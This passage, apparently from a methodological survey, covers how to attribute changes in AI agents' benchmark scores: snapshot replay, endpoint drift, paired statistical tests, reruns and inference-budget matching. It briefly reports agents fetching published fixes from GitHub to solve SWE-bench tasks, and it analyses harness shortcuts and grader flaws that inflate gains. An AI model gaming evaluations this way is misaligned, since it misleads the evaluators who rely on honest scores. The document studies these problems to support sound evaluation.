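*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) divides what a mid-run snapshot must restore into the environment state, such as files and databases, and the process state, such as open connections and random number streams. Its experiment shows the effect of omitting one item of process state.

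The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose simulated tools can fail at random, and custom software for taking snapshots. A fixed script, not a language model, made the correct tool calls and retried after failures, up to ten times for each item it had to fill in. Any difference between two continuations therefore had to come from the restoration or from the random tool failures.

With the random failures switched off, the two researchers restored each state five times and compared hashes of the copies. All 144 checks passed. To test whether the check could detect errors, they changed single fields in some states, and it caught all 45 changes.

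They then switched on tool failures at rates of 5% and 20% and took snapshots at 24 points, covering six domains, two task sizes and two stages of the run. At each point, they let the original run continue and compared it with several kinds of copy. The table shows how many of the 24 points had continuations that differed.

| Comparison | 5% failures | 20% failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original run and a fresh run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
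| Original run and a state rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a restored snapshot, process started with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five such restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a restored snapshot that includes the random stream's position | 0 | 0 |

The seed determines a fixed sequence of "random" numbers, which a program uses in order. Suppose the original run had used 12 numbers by the time of the snapshot. The 13th then determines whether its next tool call succeeds or fails. A restored process with the same seed starts again at the first number, so different calls fail. All five copies restarted this way, so they matched one another at all 24 points but differed from the original at 9 and 20 of them. Once the snapshot also stored the position in the sequence, every difference disappeared.

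The restored copies differed from the original about as much as an unrelated run would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that independent random sequences would differ at about 45% of the points for the lower failure rate and 84% for the higher one, and the restored copies differed at 38% and 83%. In another version of the experiment, where all runs used a single fixed seed, the copies differed from the original at 18 and 24 points. The researchers chose the main version after seeing both sets of results, but their choice made the problem look smaller.

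Using the same seed for every copy is normally good practice, but here it hid the error because all the copies made the same mistake. In an earlier experiment without seeds, the five copies disagreed with one another at 17 and 22 of the 24 points, which would have alerted anyone who compared them. An evaluator must therefore check restored copies against the original run or a separate reconstruction of it, not only against each other.

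The final grade was the same in every condition because the script kept retrying until it succeeded, so someone who compared only grades would have reported perfect restoration. The imperfect restoration may not matter for estimating an average score, since the restored runs still had tool failures at the intended rate. But five copies that share a seed and a starting position experience the same failures, so they provide only one observation of tool failures instead of five. The experiment didn't use a real model, so it is unknown whether such differences would change the behavior of an agent that does.

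### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who draws conclusions from a restored state should publish a replay certificate. The certificate gives the snapshot's replay fidelity, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when nothing is edited in either. What counts as agreement depends on the conclusion being drawn.

Some claims are about one particular run, for example that it would have succeeded if the agent had not misread a file at step 12. For these claims, the certificate has to show exact replay, meaning that the restored run matches the original bit for bit when both use the same random numbers and a deterministic script makes the decisions.

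Other claims are about how often runs succeed from a given state. For these claims, individual runs may differ, but the certificate has to show that restored and original runs give similar results on a named measure, within a margin the researcher sets beforehand. This requires repeated runs of both kinds and evidence that the test would detect a real difference.

Their rule for accepting a state requires that five restored copies have the same hash and grade, and that an unedited restored run match a separately executed reference at the rate or within the margin fixed in advance. They have not yet run the larger study for which they wrote this rule. They reviewed existing replay methods for agents and found none that reported such a measurement.

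A certificate covers only what its test exercised. Finding 0 differences in 24 states is still consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, by the usual 95% limit, and that limit assumes the states were sampled at random, which these were not. The result also can't show that the snapshot is complete, because a different continuation might depend on something the snapshot omits.

Some restorations fail without any error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied database files back into AppWorld, the program kept using the databases already in memory. They discovered this only by hashing the restored state. When they cleared the memory before restoring, all 25 restored copies matched. They did not test AppWorld's own save and load functions, so the warning applies to people who write their own.

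Replaying the recorded steps from the beginning is an alternative to storing the state, and it worked at all 24 points in their experiment. But the replayed state also needs checking. A study of context compression by Min and colleagues rebuilt 590 AppWorld states this way and compared hashes to confirm that both runs in each pair used the same task and recorded code. This check does not confirm that the resulting states were the same.

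### Hosted models, retired models and changing websites

Most evaluators use a model hosted on someone else's servers, so they can't store a copy of it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four comparable replies matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. Four replies are a very small sample, but evaluators clearly can't assume that a hosted model will allow exact replay.

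Many runs average out the differences from one reply to the next, but not a lasting change to the model, which the provider may not announce. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change while a service keeps responding normally: weights, tokenizer, numerical precision, inference software, caching, routing and hardware. The paper's monitor sends a fixed set of prompts at intervals and tests whether the distribution of replies has shifted. When it was used on the same model at several providers, some were considerably more stable than others.

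Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often such changes happen. Their test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages. With a_i for the average log probability of token i in one period, b_i for its average in the next, and n tokens in all, the statistic is

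S = (1/n) · [|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|]

They applied it every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each being one model at one provider, and compared each set of 24 readings with the next. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

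That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At this rate, roughly one endpoint in five would change between two evaluations three months apart. Rates varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. The test also works only on endpoints that reveal log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

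No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and a shift in the probabilities after "x" does not show whether an agent's score would change. For services that hide log probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a test that needs only the replies, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

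Monitoring can help an evaluator identify which comparisons to distrust, but it can't restore the old model. This problem affects even careful experiments. For example, an ablation of tool descriptions, covered in a later section, ran on a provider without fixed versions. Fixed versions do not last forever either. Liu and Li (2026) observe in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that providers retire model versions, tools change their schemas and websites change their content. They add that few leaderboards keep the environment images, model details and replayable logs that would help separate these causes.

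### Rerunning the old configuration next to the new one

When some things can't be frozen, the evaluator can let them change for both agents at once. Instead of comparing the new agent's score with an old published number, they run the old configuration again, on the same machines and in the same days as the new one. Write Y_old and Y_new for the two expected scores, and suppose that the first evaluation took place in March and the second in June. Then

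Y_new(June) − Y_old(March) = [Y_new(June) − Y_old(June)] + [Y_old(June) − Y_old(March)]

The first bracket is the effect of the update under June's conditions, and the second is the drift in everything outside the update. In an invented example, the old agent scored 40 in March and the new one scored 47 in June, an apparent gain of 7 points. The old agent scores 44 when rerun in June, so the update accounts for 3 of those points and drift for the other 4. Alternating the two agents task by task is best, because a change partway through the evaluation then affects both about equally.

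The update's effect in June may differ from its effect in March. If a website has since added a login page that only the new browsing tool can handle, the new tool has an advantage in the June comparison that it would not have had in March. The June result is still the right one for someone deciding what to use in June.

Silent changes to a model are more serious. If both agents call the same endpoint, a change to the model affects both. But if the update replaced the model, the agents call different endpoints, and the provider may have changed only the old one. The rerun would then use an altered model under the old name, and its score may make the new model look better or worse than it should. Monitoring the old endpoint since March would at least reveal the change.

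If the provider has retired the old model, the rerun is impossible. An evaluator can prepare for this by keeping an open-weight model on their own hardware and running it in every evaluation. Changes in its score indicate how far the environment has drifted, though only through the drift's effect on that model. Saved outputs from the old runs also help, because a new grader can score them without rerunning the old model.

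A concurrent rerun measures the whole update more fairly but does not separate the effects of its parts. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, treats changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update and calls for testing each change separately before testing both together.

Finally, one rerun is a noisy measurement. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs of the same configuration, even at temperature zero, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points. In the invented example, chance could plausibly account for the 3-point improvement, and perhaps for the 4-point drift.

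## Paired comparisons and unchanged reruns

Chance still affects the results when an evaluator runs the old and new configurations side by side. Pairing, which means running both configurations on the same tasks, removes most of the noise from differences in task difficulty. Rerunning an unchanged configuration shows how much outcomes vary from one attempt to the next.

### Taking the difference task by task

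To make a paired comparison, run both configurations on the same N tasks, subtract the old grade from the new grade on each task, and average the N differences. With a_i for the old configuration's grade on task i and b_i for the new one's, the estimate is

D = (1/N) · [(b_1 − a_1) + … + (b_N − a_N)]

Pairing changes the margin of error but not the estimate, because D equals the difference between the two overall scores. In this invented example, each configuration attempts five tasks, ten times each, and the table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

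| Task | Old configuration | New configuration | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 48 | 54 | +6 |

The pass rates range from 10% to 100%, mostly because some tasks are much harder than others. Both configurations ran the same tasks, and the differences on each task range only from 0 to 10 points. The average gain is 6 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Treating the two columns as separate samples would give a standard error of 21.7 points, because the calculation would have to allow for the possibility that the new configuration drew easier tasks.

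In general, the variance of the differences is

Var(b − a) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 · Cov(a, b)

The covariance is large when the same tasks are easy for both configurations, as is usually the case for two versions of one agent. Pairing helps less when the configurations succeed on different tasks.

After pairing removes the differences in task difficulty, much of the remaining noise comes from variation between attempts at the same task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons of language models, variation in a model's answers to the same question typically added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several attempts per task can therefore add a lot of power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size.

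### Counting the tasks whose outcome changed

If each configuration attempts each task once and passes or fails, every difference is −1, 0 or +1. Tasks that both pass or both fail add nothing to the difference, and McNemar's exact test ignores them. Suppose that only the new configuration solves b tasks and only the old one solves c. If the two are equally good, each of these m = b + c tasks is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that m coin tosses would split at least this unevenly:

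p = 2 · (1/2)^m · Σ over k from max(b, c) to m of C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of m, and p is capped at 1.

In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, both configurations solve 50, neither solves 34, only the new one solves 12 and only the old one solves 4. The new configuration leads by 62% to 54%, but the exact test gives a p-value of 0.077, so the lead is not significant at the usual 5% level. A common approximation, which compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, gives 0.046 for the same data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a real case of this disagreement, for two models with close scores on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. The approximation gave 0.049 and the exact test 0.054.

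The exact test also has a minimum detectable gap. When all m changed outcomes favor the same configuration, p = 2 · (1/2)^m, which is 0.063 for five tasks and 0.031 for six. At least six tasks must therefore change to reach p < 0.05, so the smallest detectable gap on N tasks is 6/N. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates this minimum for several small benchmarks, including 12.5 points for a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks and 18.2 points for the 33 tasks of AssistantBench. The best and worst AssistantBench agents differ by only 15.2 points, so the test cannot separate any two agents on that benchmark.

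Real comparisons need larger gaps than the minimum, because some outcomes usually change in each direction. In simulations with realistic patterns of disagreement, the 48 SWE-bench tasks required a true gap of 20.7 points for 80% power. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that, with 60 tasks, a change that truly improved 5% of them would produce a significant result only 7.9% of the time, and that detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks. A nonsignificant result on a few dozen tasks is therefore weak evidence that a change had no effect.

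### Several runs of each task

Repeated attempts reduce noise, but the evaluator can't count them as additional tasks in McNemar's test. Suppose the new configuration beats the old one on two tasks in all three runs, and they tie on every other task. Pooling the runs gives six wins and no losses, for a p-value of 0.031. But only two tasks show a difference. If each were equally likely to favor either configuration, both tasks would favor the same configuration half the time, so the p-value should be 0.5. For this reason, *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in coding agents, does not use the pooled test for its main results, since it would treat up to 180 outcomes from 60 test items and three runs as independent.

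The usual solution is a task-level bootstrap:

1. For each task, average the grades over the runs of each configuration and take the difference.
2. Draw N tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and average their differences.
3. Repeat the draw many times, typically 10,000.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages as the confidence interval.

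*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, uses McNemar's exact test on a benchmark it ran once and the bootstrap on two benchmarks it ran three times per condition.

The bootstrap assumes that the tasks are independent, so it does not account for a problem that affects an entire run, such as a slow server on the day one configuration ran. Alternating the configurations task by task protects against this, as it does against drift.

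### Why an unchanged rerun is needed

Suppose a developer replaces a harness and finds that six of 45 tasks have a different outcome. Before reading those six transcripts to explain what the new harness did better or worse, the developer needs to rerun the old configuration to see how many outcomes change when the harness stays the same.

The share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs is the flip rate. A task that an agent passes with probability p flips between two runs of the same configuration with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for p = 0.5 and 18% for p = 0.9. If the new configuration passes with probability q, the task flips between old and new with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two configurations' own rerun rates gives

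[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The extra flips caused by a real change therefore depend on the square of its effect. If a new harness raises the pass probability from 50% to 60% on every task, the score rises by 10 points, but the flip rate exceeds the rerun rate by only 1 point. A flip rate close to the rerun rate shows that individual changed outcomes are mostly noise, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect on the average score. The evaluator needs the paired difference to measure that effect.

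### Three harnesses with seven models

Earlier harness comparisons rarely included reruns. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han made reruns the main control. They tested three harnesses as shipped: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two have specialized file tools and long system prompts, and automatically shorten the history, while mini-SWE-agent has one command-line tool and doesn't manage the history. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three harnesses and reran every model in at least one.

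The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had estimated at over an hour of work. Four of the models also attempted 447 others, of which 445 could usually be scored. The agents had no web access, because in earlier runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

On the hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a switch to another harness and 26% for a switch to another model. By the formula above, the extra 13 points from switching models correspond to a typical difference of about 36 points between two models' chances of passing the same task. This figure is rough because the medians come from different sets of runs.

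Harnesses also did not reliably win the same tasks again when rerun. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in both of two runs. The same harness won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. A developer who attributed a first-run win to features of the winning harness would often have seen the other harness win the second run.

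No harness was best overall. Each had the highest score on two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the remaining model. The average differences on the hard tasks were 0.4 to 1.5 points, with intervals that included zero. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out moderate differences for a single model. At the observed rate of disagreement, a comparison would detect a true difference of 12.9 points only half the time, and no difference would reach 80% power. With 447 tasks, the detectable difference falls to 5.2 points.

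The larger set therefore let Liu and Han bound the size of the differences. They checked whether each comparison's whole 90% confidence interval lay within 5 points of zero, which is a stricter test than finding no significant difference. Eight of the twelve comparisons passed, and the four that failed all involved OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

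OpenCode also produced the two largest harness effects, in opposite directions. The table shows its score minus that of each other harness, in points.

| Model and tasks | OpenCode minus Claude Code | OpenCode minus mini-SWE-agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, larger set | −7.9 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard tasks | +7.8 | +14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | +0.2 | +1.8 |

The deficit with Qwen is better established than the 14.4-point lead. It comes from about 445 tasks, though with only one run per harness, and OpenCode also trailed on the hard tasks over two runs. The lead held up in a rerun, with 27 tasks solved in each run against 21 and 20. But it is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, and the lead of under 2 points on the larger set suggests that it is partly luck or specific to hard tasks. Either way, a harness's advantage with one model poorly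 predicts its advantage with another. A later section covers experiments that estimate this interaction formally.

A single run can mislead even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which was significant after correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. If Liu and Han had done only the second run, they would probably have reported a harness effect.

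### Two smaller harness comparisons

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each combination attempted the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro once. With Qwen, the harnesses scored 48%, 50% and 50%, and with MiniMax they scored 38%, 46% and 46%.

The largest difference, 8 points, had a 95% bootstrap interval from −18 to 0. It amounts to a net difference of four tasks, for which McNemar's exact test can't give a p-value below 0.125. The solved-task counts in the paper's failure breakdown are slightly different and would make the difference five tasks, still fewer than the six needed for p < 0.05. The study included no rerun, so it can't show whether repeating the same harness would have changed the score as much. Its much larger finding concerns tokens, which the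 next section discusses.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested whether a model does better in its own vendor's harness. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both also ran in deepagents, a harness that supports models from several vendors. The tasks were private or published after the models' training cutoffs, so that the models would not have seen the answers. Each configuration attempted 80 tasks twice.

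The vendor's harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Opus (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). These intervals come from a bootstrap over tasks. Arjmandi treats McNemar's test on individual runs as supplementary because two runs of the same task are correlated. The study found no clear advantage for the vendor's harness, but it didn't rule out one of several points. The result applies to an unusual mix of tasks, because the two vendors' own agents had disagreed on 30% of them in a screening run, compared with 9.4% of the full collection.

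The small average for Opus may combine two larger, opposite effects. Its vendor's harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 repository tasks and led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. These effects nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. A test that shuffled the task types at random gave p = 0.003 for the difference between the two effects. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and other divisions were possible, so the p-value overstates the evidence. A new experiment would have to specify the division in advance.

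### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on whether the comparison is between two fixed agents or between two methods for producing agents. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied methods that automatically revise an agent's prompts, skills, memory or harness code while leaving its weights unchanged. Each run of such a method can produce a different agent, so the variance of a reported score has two parts:

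Var(score) = σ² + τ²

Evaluation noise, σ², is the variance between repeated tests of the same agent. Run-to-run variance, τ², is the variance in true quality among agents from separate runs of the same method. To separate them, an evaluator runs the method several times and tests each resulting agent M times. The variance among one agent's test scores gives σ². The variance of the agents' average scores is τ² + σ²/M, so subtracting σ²/M leaves τ².

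Zeng and colleagues did this for seven methods on four benchmarks, with up to six models. The work took 1,030 runs of the methods and more than 2.1 million test attempts. Evaluation noise had a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench. The run-to-run standard deviation ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

If each run is evaluated once, the number of runs needed per method to detect a true difference Δ is

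N = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ² + τ²) / Δ²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. With a total standard deviation of 4.1 points, which is typical for Terminal-Bench, the formula gives 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 4.1² / 3.4² = 22.8, so detecting a 3.4-point difference takes 23 runs of each method. None of the 171 results in the survey included a variance estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one run. In a simulation using the measured scores, one run per method identified the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

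Testing each agent many times would reduce the number of runs required from 23 to about three, because most of the variance on Terminal-Bench is evaluation noise. For two fixed configurations, the usual case in attribution, τ² drops out of the formula. If the standard deviation between reruns is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain on a given set of tasks then requires nine runs of each configuration.

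### Large gains that depend on the grader

Reruns reduce only random error. If the grader makes the same mistake every time, repeated runs will make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains from automatic revision on twelve benchmarks and found that many came from such mistakes.

On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader supplied with one method read formula cells without calculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. Automatically revising the prompt raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 33.5% to 64.6%, but adding one sentence to the original prompt, telling the model to write values instead of formulas, raised the score from 33.5% to 62.5%. When Zeng and colleagues used a grader that calculated the formulas, the model scored 58.0% with the original prompt and 64.7% with the revised one, so the gain from revision fell from 31.1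 points to 6.7.

Across the benchmarks with such flaws, repairing the grading or the questions reduced the median gain from 17.6 to 0.8 points. Where the reported gain was above 3 points, adding one well-chosen sentence to the original prompt reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. Zeng and colleagues wrote these sentences after reading the revised prompts, so the test shows that one instruction was often enough, but it doesn't show that the rest of each revision was useless. On HotpotQA, a real gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair, and further runs traced it to better retrieval of supporting articles.

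The revised prompt caused the higher score on SpreadsheetBench, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent had become 31 points better at spreadsheets.

### Accepting many changes on one development set

Developers often test a series of changes on the same small set of tasks and keep each one that raises the score. Automatic revision does this without supervision. A useless change often raises the score by luck. If ten outcomes change and each is equally likely to improve or worsen, the new version scores higher 38% of the time. Over 20 such rounds, the developer would accept seven or eight useless changes on average. The change log would show a gain for each, and the sum of those gains could be large even if the agent had not improved.

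Zeng and colleagues observed this in 32 runs of two revision methods on Terminal-Bench. The methods' own records showed average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the same versions on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one, the changes ranged from +0.4 to −3.2 points.

In a separate experiment, they tested how well common selection rules choose between proposed skills, which are written instructions for the agent. Repeated testing had shown that some skills were better than others, but a rule based on one attempt per skill picked the better of two only 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Language models that read the transcripts did no better. The rules chose separately for each task, so they had less information than a score over a whole development set provides. This makes the test harder than ordinary practice, but the vanishing gains in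 the 32 runs show that the problem also occurs with full development sets.

One remedy is to measure each proposal more carefully. When Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per task instead of using one, the mean final score of one method rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, at 16 times the testing cost for each proposal. Another is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that works like a series of bets and can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient:

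1. Start with a stake of 1, and run the current and proposed versions on the same tasks, one task at a time.
2. Ignore tasks on which both versions pass or both fail.
3. Multiply the stake by 1.5 when only the proposed version passes, and by 0.5 when only the current one does.
4. Accept the change if the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the proposed version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds whenever the test stops, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test raises its false-alarm rate. The drawback is that the test requires stronger evidence. Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a change, but one loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

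ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems, using 40 development problems in a setting where no large improvement was available. A simple rule that kept every prompt change with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under this rule but stayed at its original level under PACE. PACE and fixed-size paired tests both accepted fewer than one change per run, so much of the benefit comes from requiring statistical evidence at all.

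The 5% limit applies to each proposal, so 100 useless proposals could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The proof also doesn't cover a series of proposals that adapts to results on the same development tasks. PACE can also miss small improvements. In one experiment where removing a harmful instruction could gain about 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average, while the simple rule gained the full 18 but also accepted harmful changes.

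### When two components differ

Pairing and reruns narrow the margin of error, but if two components differ, the comparison still measures only their joint effect. Whole harnesses, for example, differ in prompts, workflows and tools. The average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent could mean that none of these differences matters much, or that better tools make up for a worse prompt.

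Liu and Han also ran additional experiments to explain OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. They noticed that 34 of OpenCode's attempts on the larger set ended when a response reached the maximum length, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 attempts but almost always prompted the model to continue. To test whether the cut-off responses explained the deficit, they raised only OpenCode's length limit on 73 affected tasks, and the number of successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). In another test, they had OpenCode prompt the model to continue, and the pass rate on 41 tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4% (p = 0.29). Both pass rates rose as expected, but neither result is strong enough to show how much of the deficit the cut-off responses caused.

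## Controlling the inference budget

When Liu and Han had OpenCode prompt the model to continue after a cut-off response, they changed a workflow rule and also gave the model more tokens. Most changes to a prompt, workflow or tool set similarly alter the inference budget, which is the amount of computing the agent does on a task. More computing often raises the score by itself, so a new harness can look better designed when it only uses more computing.

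A few extra sentences in a prompt can increase token use. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) told a model to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and an unchanged limit of 10,000 reasoning tokens, the reported reasoning grew from 1,687 to 3,000 tokens per question, and accuracy on a set of multi-step questions rose from 33.8% to 36.9%. A workflow can add whole model calls, and one automatically revised workflow discussed below makes 20 per task. Tool output adds tokens because the harness resends each result to the model on every later turn. The three harnesses in Vats and Golev's comparison differed far more in token use than in score.

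### What a user gets and what the design adds

Spending lies on the causal path from the design to the score: the new design makes the agent compute more, and the extra computing raises the score. Whether to hold spending constant therefore depends on the question. Write Y(d, b) for the expected score of design d with budget b, and B(d) for the amount the design spends when nobody limits it. The total effect of the new design is

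Y(new, B(new)) − Y(old, B(old))

and its budget-matched effect at budget b is

Y(new, b) − Y(old, b)

Suppose the old design normally uses a small budget and the new one a large budget, with these invented scores:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old design | 40 | 46 |
| New design | 42 | 56 |

The total effect is 16 points, and someone who switches to the new agent as shipped will get all 16 but will also pay more to run it. Someone who wants to know whether the design helps apart from the larger budget needs the matched effect, which is 10 points at the large budget but only 2 at the small one. A report of a budget-matched gain therefore needs to state the budget.

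An evaluator can match budgets by raising the old design's budget, which gives the 10, or by capping the new design's, which gives the 2. Selecting runs that happened to use the same amount of inference does not work, because usage also depends on how hard the task was and how well the run went. The selected runs can therefore be a different mix of tasks and outcomes for each design. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) found that, in simulations of power converters, a failing run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as a passing one, depending on the test condition.

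### What each unit of budget hides

| Unit | What it hides |
| --- | --- |
| Requested reasoning tokens | how many the model really used |
| Reported output tokens | everything the model had to read |
| Input and output tokens together | how much of the input came from a cache |
| Model calls | the length of each call |
| Agent steps | the cost of a step, and calls made between steps |
| Time | the speed of the hardware, and waiting for tools |
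| Money | price changes, and price differences between models |

The amount of reasoning a model does can differ greatly from the amount requested. Google's documentation describes the reasoning budget for its Gemini models as a guide, not a hard limit. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the service reported using 1,687 on average, but the reasoning text it returned came to only about 359 tokens, estimated from the word count. They suspect that the reported figure includes internal reasoning that the service doesn't return. They matched the requested budget because it was the only quantity they could control.

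In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) counted all output tokens instead, including hidden reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents. In a check on one Gemini model, reasoning made up 82% of the output. About 7% of the calls returned no breakdown of their output, so counting only reasoning tokens would have missed them. The costs that Yang and Shi calculated from their token records were within 1% of the providers' bills.

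Input tokens are harder to count sensibly because the server usually caches the processed form of any history it has already received. In 693 runs by Li and colleagues, input made up 99.0% of the counted tokens, and 94.9% of that input came from the cache. The server computed only 6.0% of the counted tokens, so an energy estimate based on the full count would be about 17 times too high. Yang and Shi calculate that pricing cached input at the full rate would have overstated the cost of their Gemini agent by 42%.

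Limits on calls or steps are easy to enforce, but a single call can use a huge number of tokens. Yang and Shi saw calls to one hosted model use about 131,000 reasoning tokens and exhaust the whole allowance for a conversation. Time depends on where the model runs. On the same construction task, Li and colleagues' local model generated 22 tokens per second and their cloud model generated 55.

Evaluators can use prices to combine input and output tokens into one number. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) converted input tokens to output tokens according to their relative price and gave each method 10 million of these units. This is convenient within one study, but the conversion rate changes whenever the provider changes its prices. Reporting input tokens, cached input tokens, output tokens and calls separately lets readers apply their own rate.

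### Harness-Delta Attribution

The most detailed attempt to separate spending from design concerns automatic revision of the kind Zeng and colleagues studied, also called harness evolution, which keeps the harness that scores best on a set of search tasks. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the resulting gain into three parts. Write S for a harness's score on the search tasks, H_0 for the original harness and H_new for the evolved one. The procedure is:

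1. Run H_0 and H_new on the same tasks. If a paired bootstrap finds no significant gain, stop.
2. Build a compute-matched baseline, H_scale, by giving the original harness as much inference as the evolved one uses on average. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many calls, H_scale might run the original ten times and take a majority vote. If the evolved harness uses no more than the original, H_scale is simply H_0.
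3. Build a neutralized harness, H_neutral, by disabling the shortcuts found in the evolved harness and leaving the rest of it alone. A shortcut is anything that exploits a peculiarity of the benchmark, such as a table of stored answers.
4. Calculate the three parts.

Test-time scaling: T = S(H_scale) − S(H_0)

Overfitting: O = S(H_new) − S(H_neutral)

Residual: G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scale)

The three parts always add up to the total gain, S(H_new) − S(H_0). An AI agent proposes how to match the compute and which shortcuts to disable, and a person reviews both proposals.

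One of their cases used Meta-Harness, a program that rewrites harness code, to improve a harness for the small model Qwen3-4B. The score on 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose by 27.1 points (13 tasks). Two notable additions to the harness were a notice to the model when a command had failed to change any file, and a warning to trim any patch with at least 12 added or 8 deleted lines. The notice is useful in any repository, but the warning was based on the sizes of successful patches on the search tasks, so Ding and colleagues classed it as a shortcut.

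Disabling the size rule removed three tasks, or 23% of the gain. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original. To match this, the original harness was given three attempts per task instead of two, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. That recovered another three tasks, or 23% of the gain. Neither the size rule nor the extra calls account for the other seven tasks, which make up 54% of the gain.

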